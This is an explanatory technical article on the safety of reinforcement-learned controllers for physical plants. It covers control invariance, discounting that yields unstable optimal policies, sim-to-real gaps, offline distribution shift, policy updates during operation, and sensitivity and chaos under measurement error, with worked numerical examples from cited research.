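# Reinforcement learning in safety-critical control: unpredictable behaviour, safety wrappers and achievable guarantees

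## What is a learned controller, and what does safe mean for it?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which an algorithm improves a decision rule by trial and error, using a numerical reward to measure success. A rule that sends commands to a physical system, such as a reactor, an aircraft or a building's cooling plant, is a learned controller. Researchers have used the method to race drones and to make four-legged robots walk, tasks whose physics is hard to write down accurately. Nobody derives the rule from an analysis of the machine, which makes the method appealing but also creates the safety problem.

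The subject draws on reinforcement learning and control theory. Reinforcement learning developed on simulators, where an algorithm can run millions of trials, often with no safety limits, and its researchers judge a method largely by benchmark scores. Control theorists developed their field on physical machines and usually expect a mathematical certificate of stability or safety. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, attribute much of the present gap between the fields to this difference between simulators and physical machines.

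### A controller and its plant

A driverless car on a test track must drive up to a wall and stop 2 m in front of it. In this example, the car is the plant, meaning the physical system that the controller acts on. Ten times a second, the car's sensors measure its distance to the wall, d, and its speed towards the wall, v. The controller uses these measurements to choose an action, here an acceleration u, which is negative when the car brakes. The brakes can decelerate the car by at most 5 m/s². Outside influences that also change the car's motion, such as a slope or a gust of wind, are called disturbances.

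The state of a plant is the set of quantities that, together with the actions and disturbances to come, determine what it does next. For the car, distance and speed are enough. Distance alone is not, since a car 20 m from the wall may be crawling or racing. In the notation of Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, plant and controller together read

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ),  uₖ = π(xₖ)

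where x is the state, u the action, w the disturbance and k the number of the time step. The function f stands for the physics of the plant. The function π is the policy, the rule that turns measurements into actions. In practice, as Schoellig and colleagues point out, designers often feed a policy every measurement they have without knowing whether these make up the full state.

A fixed timetable of braking commands would be open-loop control. If the track slopes, the car stops in the wrong place and nothing corrects it. A policy that uses fresh measurements at every step closes the loop, because each action changes the next measurement, which changes the next action. We must therefore judge a controller together with its plant, since a rule that works on a light car may fail on a heavy one.

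An engineer who knows the physics can design the policy on paper. One candidate is u = 0.25(d − 2) − v, with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second. If e = d − 2 is the distance still to go, Newton's laws give the closed-loop equation ë + ė + 0.25e = 0, whose solutions decay to zero. A car that starts from rest rolls up to the 2 m mark without passing it. The numbers 0.25 and 1 determine the car's behaviour, so the engineer can predict it before the first run, provided the model is right and the brakes stay within their limit.

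### Learning the policy from reward

In reinforcement learning the designer writes down a reward instead: a number r for each step that says how good the state and action were. For the car it could be minus the squared distance from the 2 m mark, with a large penalty for hitting the wall. Control engineers usually write the same thing with the sign reversed and call it a cost. The training algorithm then looks for the policy with the largest expected discounted return,

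J(π) = E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … )

where E denotes the average over chance events and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away has 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The physics of the car appears nowhere in the designer's instructions. It enters only through the states and rewards that the trials produce.

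The policy is usually a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A common family of algorithms, called actor-critic, trains two networks side by side. The actor is the policy, and during training it outputs a probability for each possible action, so that the trials contain some variety. The critic estimates Q(x, u), the return to expect after taking action u in state x. After a trial step the algorithm shifts the actor's weights θ in the direction

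Q(x, u) · ∇ ln π(u | x)

where ∇ denotes the slope with respect to θ. The effect is to make actions with a high estimated return more probable. The expression contains no derivative of f, and this is why the method works without equations for the plant.

Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate a simpler algorithm on the cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart on a track must swing a hinged pole upright and balance it. The policy can push left, push right or do nothing. The reward is highest when the pole is upright and hardly turning and the cart is near the middle, and a trial ends when the cart leaves its bounds. A network estimates the return for each action, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. During training it sometimes picks one at random, since it might otherwise never find a better one. The finished policy swings the pole up quickly and holds it there,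 but performance during training was erratic and at times got worse.

On a real machine such trials could break something, so engineers commonly train the policy in a simulator, a program that computes how the plant would respond, and then move the policy to the hardware. The difference between simulator and plant is one form of model error. Engineers often address it with domain randomization, which means varying the simulator's masses, frictions and delays from trial to trial so that the policy has to work on a range of plants. This reduces performance somewhat, and Schoellig and colleagues warn that the size of the reduction is hard to know in advance.

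The term "model-free" can therefore mislead. A model-free algorithm learns no model of the plant, but it may still train entirely inside a simulator that somebody else built. Model-free methods need a great deal of data and have no built-in guarantee. In model-based reinforcement learning, the algorithm also fits a model of the plant to the data. It can use that model to generate extra practice trials or to plan ahead each time it picks an action. Offline learning is defined by the source of its data, which is a fixed record such as five years of logs from a chemical plant. The algorithm cannot try anything out, so the resulting policy may steer the plant into states, or choose actions, for which the record holds few examples.

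### Policies that stop learning and policies that continue

Training can end before deployment or continue while the policy controls the plant. A frozen policy has fixed weights, so the same measurements always produce the same action unless the policy includes deliberate randomness. Under continuing learning, the algorithm keeps changing the weights using data from the operating plant, so the controller in use may differ from the one engineers tested.

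The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" from "learning" systems in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in 2024, and wants different assurance methods for each. Engineers can do the safety work for a learned system during design and validation, but a learning system may adapt in ways that weaken its original "safety profile", an FAA phrase quoted in the Military & Aerospace Electronics article *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

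Learning in service is old, and it does not rule out proof. Adaptive control, which dates from the 1960s, adjusts a controller's parameters while the plant runs. Vernade and colleagues illustrate it on a simulated joint whose friction drops abruptly halfway through the run, from a damping coefficient of 10 to 0.1. The controller retunes itself within moments, and the joint keeps following its prescribed path. Adaptive control can guarantee that the tracking error shrinks, but only under strong assumptions. The engineer must know the channels through which the actions affect the plant, and some setting of the adjustable parameters must make the plant behave exactly as desired. There are no comparable assumptions on which to base a proof for a large neural network that continues to learn from reward alone.

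### Stability, constraints and invariance

"Safe" covers several properties, and a controller can have one without another. Stability is about small pushes. A closed loop is stable at an intended operating point x̄ if a state that starts near x̄ stays near it:

‖xₖ − x̄‖ ≤ α(‖x₀ − x̄‖) for every k, whenever ‖x₀ − x̄‖ < r

Here ‖·‖ measures distance, r is a positive radius, and α is a continuous increasing function with α(0) = 0, so the smaller the push, the closer the state must stay to x̄. If the state also converges to x̄, the loop is asymptotically stable.

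A constraint is a limit that the plant must never cross, such as a maximum temperature or, for the car, the wall. Written as a formula, constraint satisfaction means

g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0 for every k

with g = −d for the car. Stability does not imply this. Suppose the engineer weakens the speed term in the law above and uses u = 0.25(d − 2) − 0.2v. The equation of motion is still asymptotically stable. But a car that starts from rest at 12 m would, on its first swing, run 5.3 m past the stopping mark, and the wall stands 2 m past it. In the other direction, a car that shuttles for ever between 10 m and 20 m never touches the wall and never settles either.

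Much published work on safe learning does not guarantee that a controller will never break a safety limit. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) distinguish hard constraints, which hold at every step, from probabilistic ones, which hold with at least a stated probability p, and soft ones, which training only encourages. If p is 0.99 at each step and the controller takes ten steps a second, it could break the limit in an average of six steps a minute and still meet its specification. One common soft constraint bounds only the average total violation per run, so a rare run can still have very large violations.

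Checking a hard constraint only at the present moment is not enough to establish safety. Suppose the car is 20 m from the wall and moving at 16 m/s. It satisfies the constraint, but its stopping distance under full braking is v²/(2 · 5) = 256/10 = 25.6 m, so no controller can prevent a crash. Even with the brakes fully on from this instant, the car reaches the wall in 1.7 seconds, still moving at about 7.5 m/s. Robotics researchers call such situations inevitable collision states, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) therefore distinguishes "collision-free" from "safe". The same problem occurs with aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a wingman who must stay 30 m from the lead aircraft and is just outside that distance, but closing too fast to turn away.

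What the engineer needs is a set of states that the plant never has to leave. A set S is control-invariant if

for every x in S there is a permitted action u with f(x, u, w) in S, whatever disturbance w occurs within the assumed bounds

If every state in S also satisfies the constraint, a plant that starts in S can satisfy it forever. For the car on level ground, ignoring the tenth of a second between commands, S consists of the states with d ≥ v²/10 while the car moves towards the wall. At 20 m, the highest speed inside S is 14.1 m/s. Under full braking, d and v²/10 shrink by equal amounts, so a car on the edge of S stays on the edge until it stops. S is the largest such set for the car. The largest such set for any plant is called the viability kernel, which *Safe Value Functions* (2021) defines as the set of states from which a controller can avoid failure for all time.

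The set depends on the model. On a wet track where the brakes manage only 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance from 16 m/s doubles to 51.2 m, and in many states that looked safe, no action can keep the system safe. Control invariance also means only that a safe action exists, not that the policy will take it, which is why Hobbs and colleagues treat safety as a property of the closed loop and not of the plant. Some engineers leave the policy as it is and put a safety wrapper between it and the plant to replace unsafe actions.

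### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call a learned controller unpredictable may be making any of three complaints. Evidence against one does little to answer the others, so it helps to separate them.

Sometimes the complaint is that the designer cannot foresee what the controller will do. Anyone can compute a network's output for one measurement, but inspecting the weights does not reveal how the network will act across the whole range of states. The car's hand-written law has two numbers, while a modest network for the same job, with two inputs and two layers of 256 units, has about 67,000, none of which corresponds to a braking distance or a speed limit. According to the FAA's roadmap, conventional aviation assurance assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of a design, and designers cannot readily do this for a system that learned its task.

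Others mean that the action changes sharply with the input. Under the hand-written law, an error of 10 cm in the measured distance changes the commanded acceleration by 0.025 m/s², which no passenger would notice. Under the cart-pole policy, a change in the pole's angle too small to measure can reverse the push wherever the estimated returns of "left" and "right" are tied for highest. Controllers that aren't learned can also switch abruptly, as a household thermostat does, but the thermostat's owner knows the temperature at which it switches.

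The remaining complaint is that a policy's behaviour outside its training conditions is unknown. A policy trained on dry tracks still outputs a command on ice, but nothing in its training tested whether that command is sensible. A smooth policy can be as wrong there as an abrupt one. Derajić points out that when a network estimates how safe a state is, a small average error on sampled states does not guarantee a small error between the samples or outside their range. The same reasoning applies to a network that chooses actions.

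A learned controller can be unpredictable in these ways without randomness or continued learning. A frozen, deterministic network gives the same command for the same measurements every time, so an engineer can replay any incident exactly. But the engineer may have had no way to foresee the command, may find that changing a measured position by a millimetre reverses it, and may have no test that resembles the conditions of the incident.

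## Why can a policy with a high reward still be unstable or unsafe?

A policy can achieve the best possible return and still drive its plant away from the operating point. This can happen even with perfect training on an exactly known plant, because an unstable policy may have the best return as defined. Ordinary training adds further causes because it uses a finite number of trials, usually in a simulator, and scores a policy by its average result.

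### Discounting can favour an unstable policy

Consider a plant with a single state x, the deviation from the operating point:

xₖ₊₁ = 1.1xₖ + uₖ

Without control, a deviation x grows by 10% a step. The designer sets the cost of each step at x² + 100u², which heavily penalises the control input u, and wants the policy with the lowest discounted sum of costs. Because the plant is linear and the cost is quadratic, the designer can find that policy exactly.

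Let V(x) be the lowest achievable total cost from state x. For problems of this kind V(x) = Px², where P is a positive number. The total is the cost of the present step plus the discounted cost of everything after it, so

Px² = min over u of { x² + 100u² + γP(1.1x + u)² }

This is a Bellman equation, and many reinforcement learning algorithms work by solving one approximately. Setting the slope with respect to u to zero gives u = −Kx, with the gain K = 1.1γP/(100 + γP). Substituting this action and dividing by x² leaves an equation for P alone, the Riccati equation:

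γP² + (100 − 122γ)P − 100 = 0

With γ = 0.8, the positive solution is P = 9.78, which gives K = 0.080. The closed loop is xₖ₊₁ = (1.1 − 0.080)xₖ = 1.020xₖ, so every deviation doubles about every 35 steps. With γ = 0.99, the gain is 0.218 and the closed-loop factor is 0.882, so every deviation halves every five or six steps.

| Discount factor γ | P | Optimal gain K | Closed-loop factor 1.1 − K | 1/(1 − γ) |
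|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9.78 | 0.080 | 1.020 (grows) | 5 |
| 0.90 | 17.3 | 0.148 | 0.952 (dies out) | 10 |
| 0.99 | 25.0 | 0.218 | 0.882 (dies out) | 100 |

A deviation can keep growing and still have a finite total cost if the discount reduces each step's weight faster than the step's cost grows. With γ = 0.8, the cost rises by about 4% per step while its weight falls by 20%. As de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Discounted LQR*, the optimal gain is guaranteed to stabilize only a hypothetical plant whose next state is √γ times the real plant's.

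A stable policy and an unstable one can have nearly the same score. With γ = 0.8, a gain of 0.11 makes deviations die out, and its cost is less than 5% above that of the optimal gain. On a plant with two states, de Brusse and colleagues computed stabilizing gains whose discounted cost was within 0.1% of the unstable optimum. An algorithm that only minimizes cost can therefore end up with an unstable policy even when a stable one scores almost as well.

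A discount factor of 0.8 is low, and 0.99 is more usual. But the effect depends on how long a step lasts. At γ = 0.99, any controller discounts a penalty 100 steps away by the same amount, but those steps take ten seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second and a tenth of a second for one that acts a thousand times a second. Engineers also have a reason to choose low values, since problems with large discount factors often require vast data sets and careful tuning, according to *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues, 2022).

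### When stability does follow from the cost

The usual way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the operating point, positive everywhere else and lower after every step. The optimal cost V is a natural candidate. Rearranging the Bellman equation shows how V changes along the optimal path:

V(next state) − V(x) = [ (1 − γ)V(x) − g(x, u) ] / γ

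where g is the cost of the present step. Without discounting, γ = 1 and V falls by exactly the cost of each step. With discounting, V falls only if g is larger than (1 − γ)V.

Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control*, turn this into a test. Suppose the one-step cost is positive away from the operating point, and V(x) is never more than C times the lowest possible one-step cost at x. The optimal policy is then stable if

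C < 1/(1 − γ)

In the example, the lowest one-step cost is x², so C equals P. The test succeeds at γ = 0.99, where C is 25.0, below the limit of 100, and fails at γ = 0.8, where C is 9.78, above the limit of 5. It also fails at γ = 0.9, although that closed loop is stable, so failing it does not show whether a loop is stable. For this plant, the test requires γ above 21/22 (about 0.955), while the optimal policy is stable whenever γ is above 5/6 (about 0.833).

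De Brusse and colleagues derived a less demanding condition, which gives the exact boundary of 5/6 for this one-state plant. For their two-state plant, a condition from earlier work required a discount factor γ of at least 0.97 and the new one required 0.30, but the optimal policy was stable above 0.12. It was also stable below 0.02, so raising γ slightly from a very low value can destroy stability. An engineer who knows a linear plant can check the closed loop directly without these conditions, but they are useful when an algorithm has learned V from data.

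*Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) proves a weaker form of stability for nonlinear plants under two assumptions. The actions must be able to steer the plant well enough (controllability), and a large deviation must eventually show up in the cost (detectability). For any bounded region of starting states and any small neighbourhood of the operating point, the state then moves from the region into the neighbourhood if the discount factor is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the plant.

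These results concern the optimal policy, which training rarely finds. Westenbroek and colleagues show how much worse than optimal a policy can be and still be stable. If its cost exceeds the optimum by at most δ times the state cost (x² in the example), it is stable when C + δ < 1/(1 − γ). In the example, this allows δ up to 75 at γ = 0.99, so a policy's total cost can be nearly four times the optimum. At γ = 0.96, it allows only about 11% more than the optimal cost. The bound on excess cost must hold at every state, whereas training usually minimizes an average over starting states.

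A designer can also build stability into the reward. A control Lyapunov function is a function V that some permitted action can always reduce by a fixed fraction. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, study the one-step cost

βV(x) + ρ · max{ 0, V(next state) − (1 − λ)V(x) }

where β and ρ are positive weights and λ is the fraction by which V should fall at each step. They prove that the optimal policy for this cost is stable near the operating point for every discount factor below 1. The proof compares it with a known controller that always reduces V by the fraction λ. That controller never pays the second term, so its total cost is at most βV(x)/(1 − γ(1 − λ)). The optimal cost can be no higher, and this bound is low enough to make the optimal cost fall at every step.

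Rewards used in practice also penalize control effort, and the guarantee then needs an extra condition. Close to the operating point it becomes

(1 − γ(1 − λ)) / (1 + c) > 1 − γ

where c is the size of the effort penalty relative to the Lyapunov term when the known controller acts. In the example with γ = 0.8, take V = x² and the controller u = −0.2x, which reduces V by 19% a step. The condition requires c below 0.76, but the penalty 100u² makes c equal to 4, so the theorem gives no guarantee. A designer who wants one must make effort cheaper or stability more valuable.

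Olkin and colleagues also trained a policy to bring a simulated mass to rest at a point, and its paths from 2,000 sampled starting states stayed within their theoretical bound. The theorem requires a valid control Lyapunov function and applies to the optimal policy. If a learned policy's actions stay within a fixed distance of the optimal ones, the state ends up near the operating point, but not necessarily at it. The proof doesn't show that training a neural network will get that close to the optimal actions.

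### Rare failures and missing terms

If a policy scores 100 in 999 test runs and −100 in one run that ends in a crash, its average score is 99.8. Training would select this policy over a more cautious one that never crashes and scores 99.7 every time. To reverse the choice, the designer would have to score a crash below −200. The score assigned to a crash therefore determines how often a policy can crash and still be selected for its better performance.

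A larger penalty helps only if crashes occur during training. If one run in a thousand ends in a crash, a batch of 100 runs has a 90% chance of containing none, and the algorithm then adjusts the policy as if the danger did not exist. Discounting also weakens the penalty's effect. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 for a crash 1,000 steps ahead counts for only 0.04 when the policy takes the action that leads to it.

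The reward may also leave out something that matters. Gaitsgory and colleagues give the example of the plant xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ + uₖ with the cost u², which penalises effort but not deviation. Without any limit on x, the optimal policy is to do nothing, which has zero cost while the deviation doubles at every step. The detectability assumption of Postoyan and colleagues excludes this kind of problem. If the designer requires x to stay between −1 and 1, doing nothing is no longer permitted, and the optimal closed loop becomes xₖ₊₁ = xₖ/(2γ), which is stable for every γ above 0.5.

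Omissions are harder to notice in a reward that works. The cart-pole reward that Schoellig and colleagues used has no term for force, so a policy can reverse its push at every step without penalty, although this could wear out a real motor. The reward is also symmetric, so a cart at −1.5 scores the same as one at 1.5. In a second experiment, they restricted the cart to positions between −1 and 2.4, which rules out −1.5, and enforced the limit with a separate filter on the actions.

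Adding the missing term to the reward penalises violations but does not impose a constraint. The policy can still earn a higher total reward by committing a small violation that brings a large gain elsewhere, and the designer has to guess a weight that makes such violations lower the total reward in every situation.

### Same settings, different policies

Training begins with random weights and uses random exploratory actions. Both are determined by the seed, a number that starts the random-number generator. In 2018 Henderson and colleagues trained several leading algorithms on simulated robots, changing only the seed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that runs of the same algorithm produced learning curves that did not overlap.

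*GzDRL* (2026), which presents a training system for the robot simulator Gazebo, measured how results on a hovering task varied with the random seed. Five runs with different seeds produced an average return of 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, or about 7% of the average. Five runs is a small sample, and the variation could be quite different on other tasks. Another five runs with the same seed produced identical networks, but this shows only that the software is repeatable, not how a policy trained with another seed would perform.

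Two policies can also behave differently while earning similar returns. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a simulated running animal that moved in visibly different ways after separate training runs under identical conditions. In a safety-critical plant, one policy might keep well away from a temperature limit while another runs just below it. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the differences between runs "lottery-like" and treats them as a practical risk for systems that learn in the real world. A policy retrained with unchanged settings is therefore a new controller, and test results for the old one do not apply to it.

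You, Molu and Abraham (2025), in *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?*, offer a partial explanation. The Bellman equation can have several solutions, and some of them give unstable policies. Take a plant in continuous time, ẋ = x + u, with cost x² + u² and no discounting. If V(x) = Px², the equation reduces to

P² − 2P − 1 = 0

with the solutions P = 1 + √2 and P = 1 − √2. The corresponding policy is u = −Px, so the closed loop is ẋ = (1 − P)x. The first solution gives ẋ = −1.41x, and deviations die out. The second gives ẋ = +1.41x, and they grow. The second P is negative, which is impossible for a sum of positive costs, but it satisfies the equation exactly. For a linear plant with n states, You and colleagues show that there are typically at least (2n)!/(n!)² solutions, of which only one is stable. That makes 6 solutions for two states and 924 for six.

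They then trained an ordinary network on a two-state version of this plant, using 10,000 sampled states. The mean squared error in the Bellman equation fell below 0.0001, which an engineer would normally read as success, but the network had learned the unstable solution and its policy made the state diverge. The outcome depended strongly on the initial weights. Building the network so that its estimate of V is always positive away from the operating point removed the problem, and this also worked on a simulated cart-pole and drone. The remedy suits tasks with a fixed operating point, which walking, for example, lacks. Methods that adjust the policy directly according to its measured return avoid the false solutions but still have the other problems with return.

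### From the simulator to the plant

A policy that is stable in the simulator may be unstable on the plant. Suppose the simulator uses a growth factor of 1.1 and training produces a gain of 0.218. If the real plant's growth factor is 1.25, the closed-loop factor is 1.25 − 0.218 = 1.032 and deviations grow. The policy keeps the plant stable for growth factors up to 1.218, but its return in the simulator does not show where that limit is.

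Domain randomization widens the limit by training on many versions of the plant, but the resulting policy can perform worse on a particular version. In the same example, suppose half the trials use the factor 1.1 and half use 1.25, with γ = 0.99. The fixed gain with the lowest average cost is about 0.40, which gives closed-loop factors of 0.70 and 0.85, so the policy is stable on both plants. But on the plant with factor 1.1, its cost rises by about 32%, from 25.0x² to 33.0x², because a gain chosen to suit both plants uses more control effort than this one requires.

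The protection also ends a short way outside the range. On a plant with factor 1.45, the same gain gives a closed-loop factor of 1.05, so deviations grow. A designer could widen the range, but performance on the original plant would worsen further. Randomizing parameters such as mass and friction also does not prepare the policy for effects missing from the simulator, such as a delay between command and motion.

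A policy that also receives past measurements can reduce this drawback. The plant's response to earlier actions gives the policy some information about which plant it is controlling, so it can use a low gain on one and a high gain on another. It still has to learn this behaviour from the randomized trials, and a plant unlike any in those trials may produce a pattern of measurements to which the policy's reaction is unknown.

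Engineers can also complete the training on hardware. Westenbroek and colleagues argue that the best performance requires real data, since nobody can model a complex machine in every detail. They added an approximate control Lyapunov function to the cost so that a small discount factor would be enough, then refined existing controllers on two machines. A cart-pole learned a robust swing-up from a single ten-second run. A four-legged robot learned to follow its commands precisely from five minutes of data, even though its Lyapunov function was based on a very crude model. These results suggest that correcting a simulator's errors need not take much data. But the policy is still changing while the machine runs under it, which is easier to accept on a small robot than on a reactor.

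### Learning from records

Offline learning uses recorded data instead of a simulator, but the policy may encounter states and actions that are rare in those records, a problem that Schoellig and colleagues call distribution shift. Errors in the estimated returns for these rare cases do more harm than random errors would, because the algorithm picks the action with the highest estimate and so tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated.

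Suppose operators have often used an action with a true return of 90, and the algorithm has estimated that return accurately. They have never tried 20 other actions, each with a true return of 80. The algorithm's estimates for these are right on average, but their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about 99, so the algorithm will usually choose an untried action that is worse than the one the operators used.

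In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm would discover the mistake by trying the action and observing a poor result, but an offline algorithm can't try actions during training. Once the policy is running on the plant, the poor action may also move the state away from the recorded conditions, where the next estimate is even less reliable. A common precaution is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions, which limits the danger but also limits how far the policy can improve on the operators.

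Training data from a simulator can also cover dangerous states poorly. As a policy improves, it visits these states less often, so most of the later data comes from normal operation. A policy that almost never approaches a temperature limit in training learns little about how to recover from states near it. More training at the same settings mostly adds examples of conditions the policy already handles well.

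### Updates during operation

When learning continues on the plant, an update that improves the return can remove a property that engineers had checked. For example, suppose the first plant in this section, xₖ₊₁ = 1.1xₖ + uₖ, starts with the tested, stable gain of 0.218, and the learning algorithm is policy iteration with γ = 0.8. Policy iteration computes the cost of the current policy, chooses the best action against that cost, and repeats.

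| Policy | Gain | Discounted cost | Closed-loop factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested controller | 0.218 | 15.3x² | 0.882 |
| After one update | 0.120 | 10.5x² | 0.980 |
| After two updates | 0.085 | 9.8x² | 1.015 |

Both updates reduce the cost, but the second makes the plant unstable. An engineer who monitored only the return would see steady improvement. The deviation would at first grow by just 1.5% a step, so even the plant's measurements might not give an early warning.

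An update can also change the policy's behaviour in states far from the data that prompted it, because a neural network uses the same weights for many states. A cooling plant's policy that learns through the summer may lose some of what it learned about winter, and the loss may go unnoticed until the first cold week. Repeating every test after every update would catch such changes if the tests covered winter conditions, but that requires a lot of testing when the weights change every few minutes.

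For linear plants, de Brusse and colleagues modified policy iteration so that every update keeps the closed loop stable. Their algorithm takes only part of the proposed step, shortening it until the new gain passes a stability check. In the example, half of the second step gives a gain of 0.1025 and a closed-loop factor of 0.997, and the cost still falls from 10.5x² to about 10.1x². They prove that a short enough step always exists and that no step raises the cost. However, the check needs the plant's equations, which many designers who choose reinforcement learning do not have.

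Under other conditions, learning can produce a stabilizing policy without a check at each step. De Brusse, Granzotto and colleagues (2024), in *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs*, prove that policy iteration produces stabilizing policies after a finite number of updates, even if the initial policy is not stabilizing, and that this number can be calculated in advance. The proof covers nonlinear plants, but it assumes that each update is exact, that deviations show up in the cost and that the discount factor is high enough for the optimal policy to be stable. Earlier policies may still be unstable, so an engineer would need to complete those updates on a model before connecting the policy to the plant.

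## How much can a small or false change in the measurements alter what the policy does?

The policies in the previous section acted on exact measurements. Real sensors are noisy, drift and report late, and anyone with access to the data link can falsify their readings. An error in one measurement changes the policy's action, which puts the plant in a different state from the one it would otherwise have reached. Even if every later measurement is exact, that difference may die out, persist or grow.

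### How an error travels round the loop

Take the plant xₖ₊₁ = 1.1xₖ + uₖ again, with the gain K, and let the sensor report x + e instead of x. The closed loop becomes

xₖ₊₁ = (1.1 − K)xₖ − Keₖ

With K = 0.218, a single error of 1 moves x by 0.218, and this deviation then shrinks by about 12% a step. If the error stays at 1, x settles K/(K − 0.1) = 1.85 away from the operating point. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 partly cancel out, so x varies with a standard deviation of only 0.46. A delay has a similar effect to a measurement error, because the policy acts on an old state.

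| Gain K | Lasting shift from a constant error of 1 | Standard deviation of x from random errors of standard deviation 1 | Longest delay with a stable loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.120 | 6.0 | 0.60 | 8 steps |
| 0.218 | 1.85 | 0.46 | 5 steps |
| 0.400 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 3 steps |

The gain of 0.400, which came from training on two versions of the plant, tolerates the most model error but the least delay. The gain of 0.120 reacts least to any one reading, but a constant measurement error displaces the plant by six times the size of the error, because so weak a correction barely holds back the plant's natural growth. Reducing a policy's sensitivity to its measurements can therefore increase the effect of measurement error on the closed loop.

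A neural network has no single gain. Its counterpart is J, the matrix of slopes of the actions with respect to the measurements, which differs from state to state. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bound how fast the action can change:

‖da/dt‖ ≤ ‖J · ds/dt‖ + ‖J‖ · ‖dε/dt‖

where a is the action, s the true state and ε the sensor error. The first term is the policy's response to real motion, and the second is amplified sensor error. For the car's hand-written law, ‖J‖ is 1.03 everywhere. For a policy that switches between "push left" and "push right", it has no finite value at the switching point.

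### Measuring how fast small differences grow

Suppose two copies of the same closed loop start a tiny distance δ₀ apart and are δₖ apart after k steps. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which the gap grows:

λ = lim (1/k) · ln( |δₖ| / |δ₀| )

as δ₀ shrinks to zero and k grows without limit. If λ is negative, the paths converge. For the one-state plant, λ is the logarithm of the closed-loop factor: −0.126 for the gain of 0.218, and +0.020 for the unstable policy whose factor was 1.020.

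With λ = 0.16 per step, a gap doubles about every four steps. A difference of 0.0001 grows to 0.0005 after 10 steps, 0.3 after 50 and 1 after 58. A sensor that is a thousand times more accurate delays this growth by only 43 steps. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is about six steps here. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses it to measure how far ahead one can usefully predict the state.

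In an unstable linear plant, the gap grows without limit. In a chaotic closed loop, nearby paths separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region, so the gap eventually stops growing. By then, the two copies may be behaving quite differently.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for trained policies on seven simulated tasks. Three simple tasks had four state variables and involved moving a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. The other four had 18 state variables and involved making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, and making a "cheetah" run. They trained policies from three seeds with each of three algorithms: Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3, which are model-free, and Dreamer V3, which learns a model and trains the policy on the model's predictions. From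 20 starting states, they displaced each state variable by 0.0001 and followed the displacements for 1,000 steps, rescaling them regularly to keep them small.

Without any control, the largest exponent was zero on every task. On the three simple tasks, SAC and TD3 made it negative, so small disturbances died out, while Dreamer V3 made it slightly positive. On the standing, walking and running tasks, every algorithm produced chaotic motion. In one example, changing the walker's torso angle by 0.0005° visibly changed the rewards after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied considerably.

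Young and Pugeault then changed Dreamer V3's training objective to penalise differences between three possible futures that its model predicts from the same state.

| Task | Exponent before | Exponent after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Cart-pole, balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Cart-pole, swing-up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
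| Walker, stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker, walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker, run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

Only one exponent became negative, and another rose. The cheetah's reward also fell by 8%. With random noise added to every measurement, the modified policies scored higher on four of the six tasks tested and about the same on the other two.

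*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026), a follow-up, traces the chaos partly to the reward. A typical reward for a walking humanoid covers only the height, angle and speed of the torso, so nothing in training stops trajectories from diverging in the other state variables. The method records a trained policy's best run, then continues training the policy with a reward for following that run in every measured variable. On six walker and humanoid tasks, this cut the exponents of SAC policies by factors of 8 to 56, with little or no loss of reward. For PPO, another common algorithm, the improvement was at most about threefold, and one exponent rose. All the exponents remained positive, and the method may work poorly when the robot starts far from the recorded run.

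### Is chaotic motion unsafe?

A chaotic loop can provably satisfy a hard constraint even though its state can't be predicted far ahead. Suppose a policy for the one-state plant can only push with full force, u = −1 when x is positive and u = +1 otherwise. If x starts between −1 and 1, it stays there, because 1.1x − 1 lies between −1 and 0.1 for every positive x up to 1, and the same argument covers negative x by symmetry. But a small gap between two runs grows by 10% a step, so λ = ln 1.1 = 0.095. If two runs start 0.0001 apart, their values of x are unrelated after about a hundred steps. Even if every measurement is wrong by up to 0.01, x stays within ±1.011.

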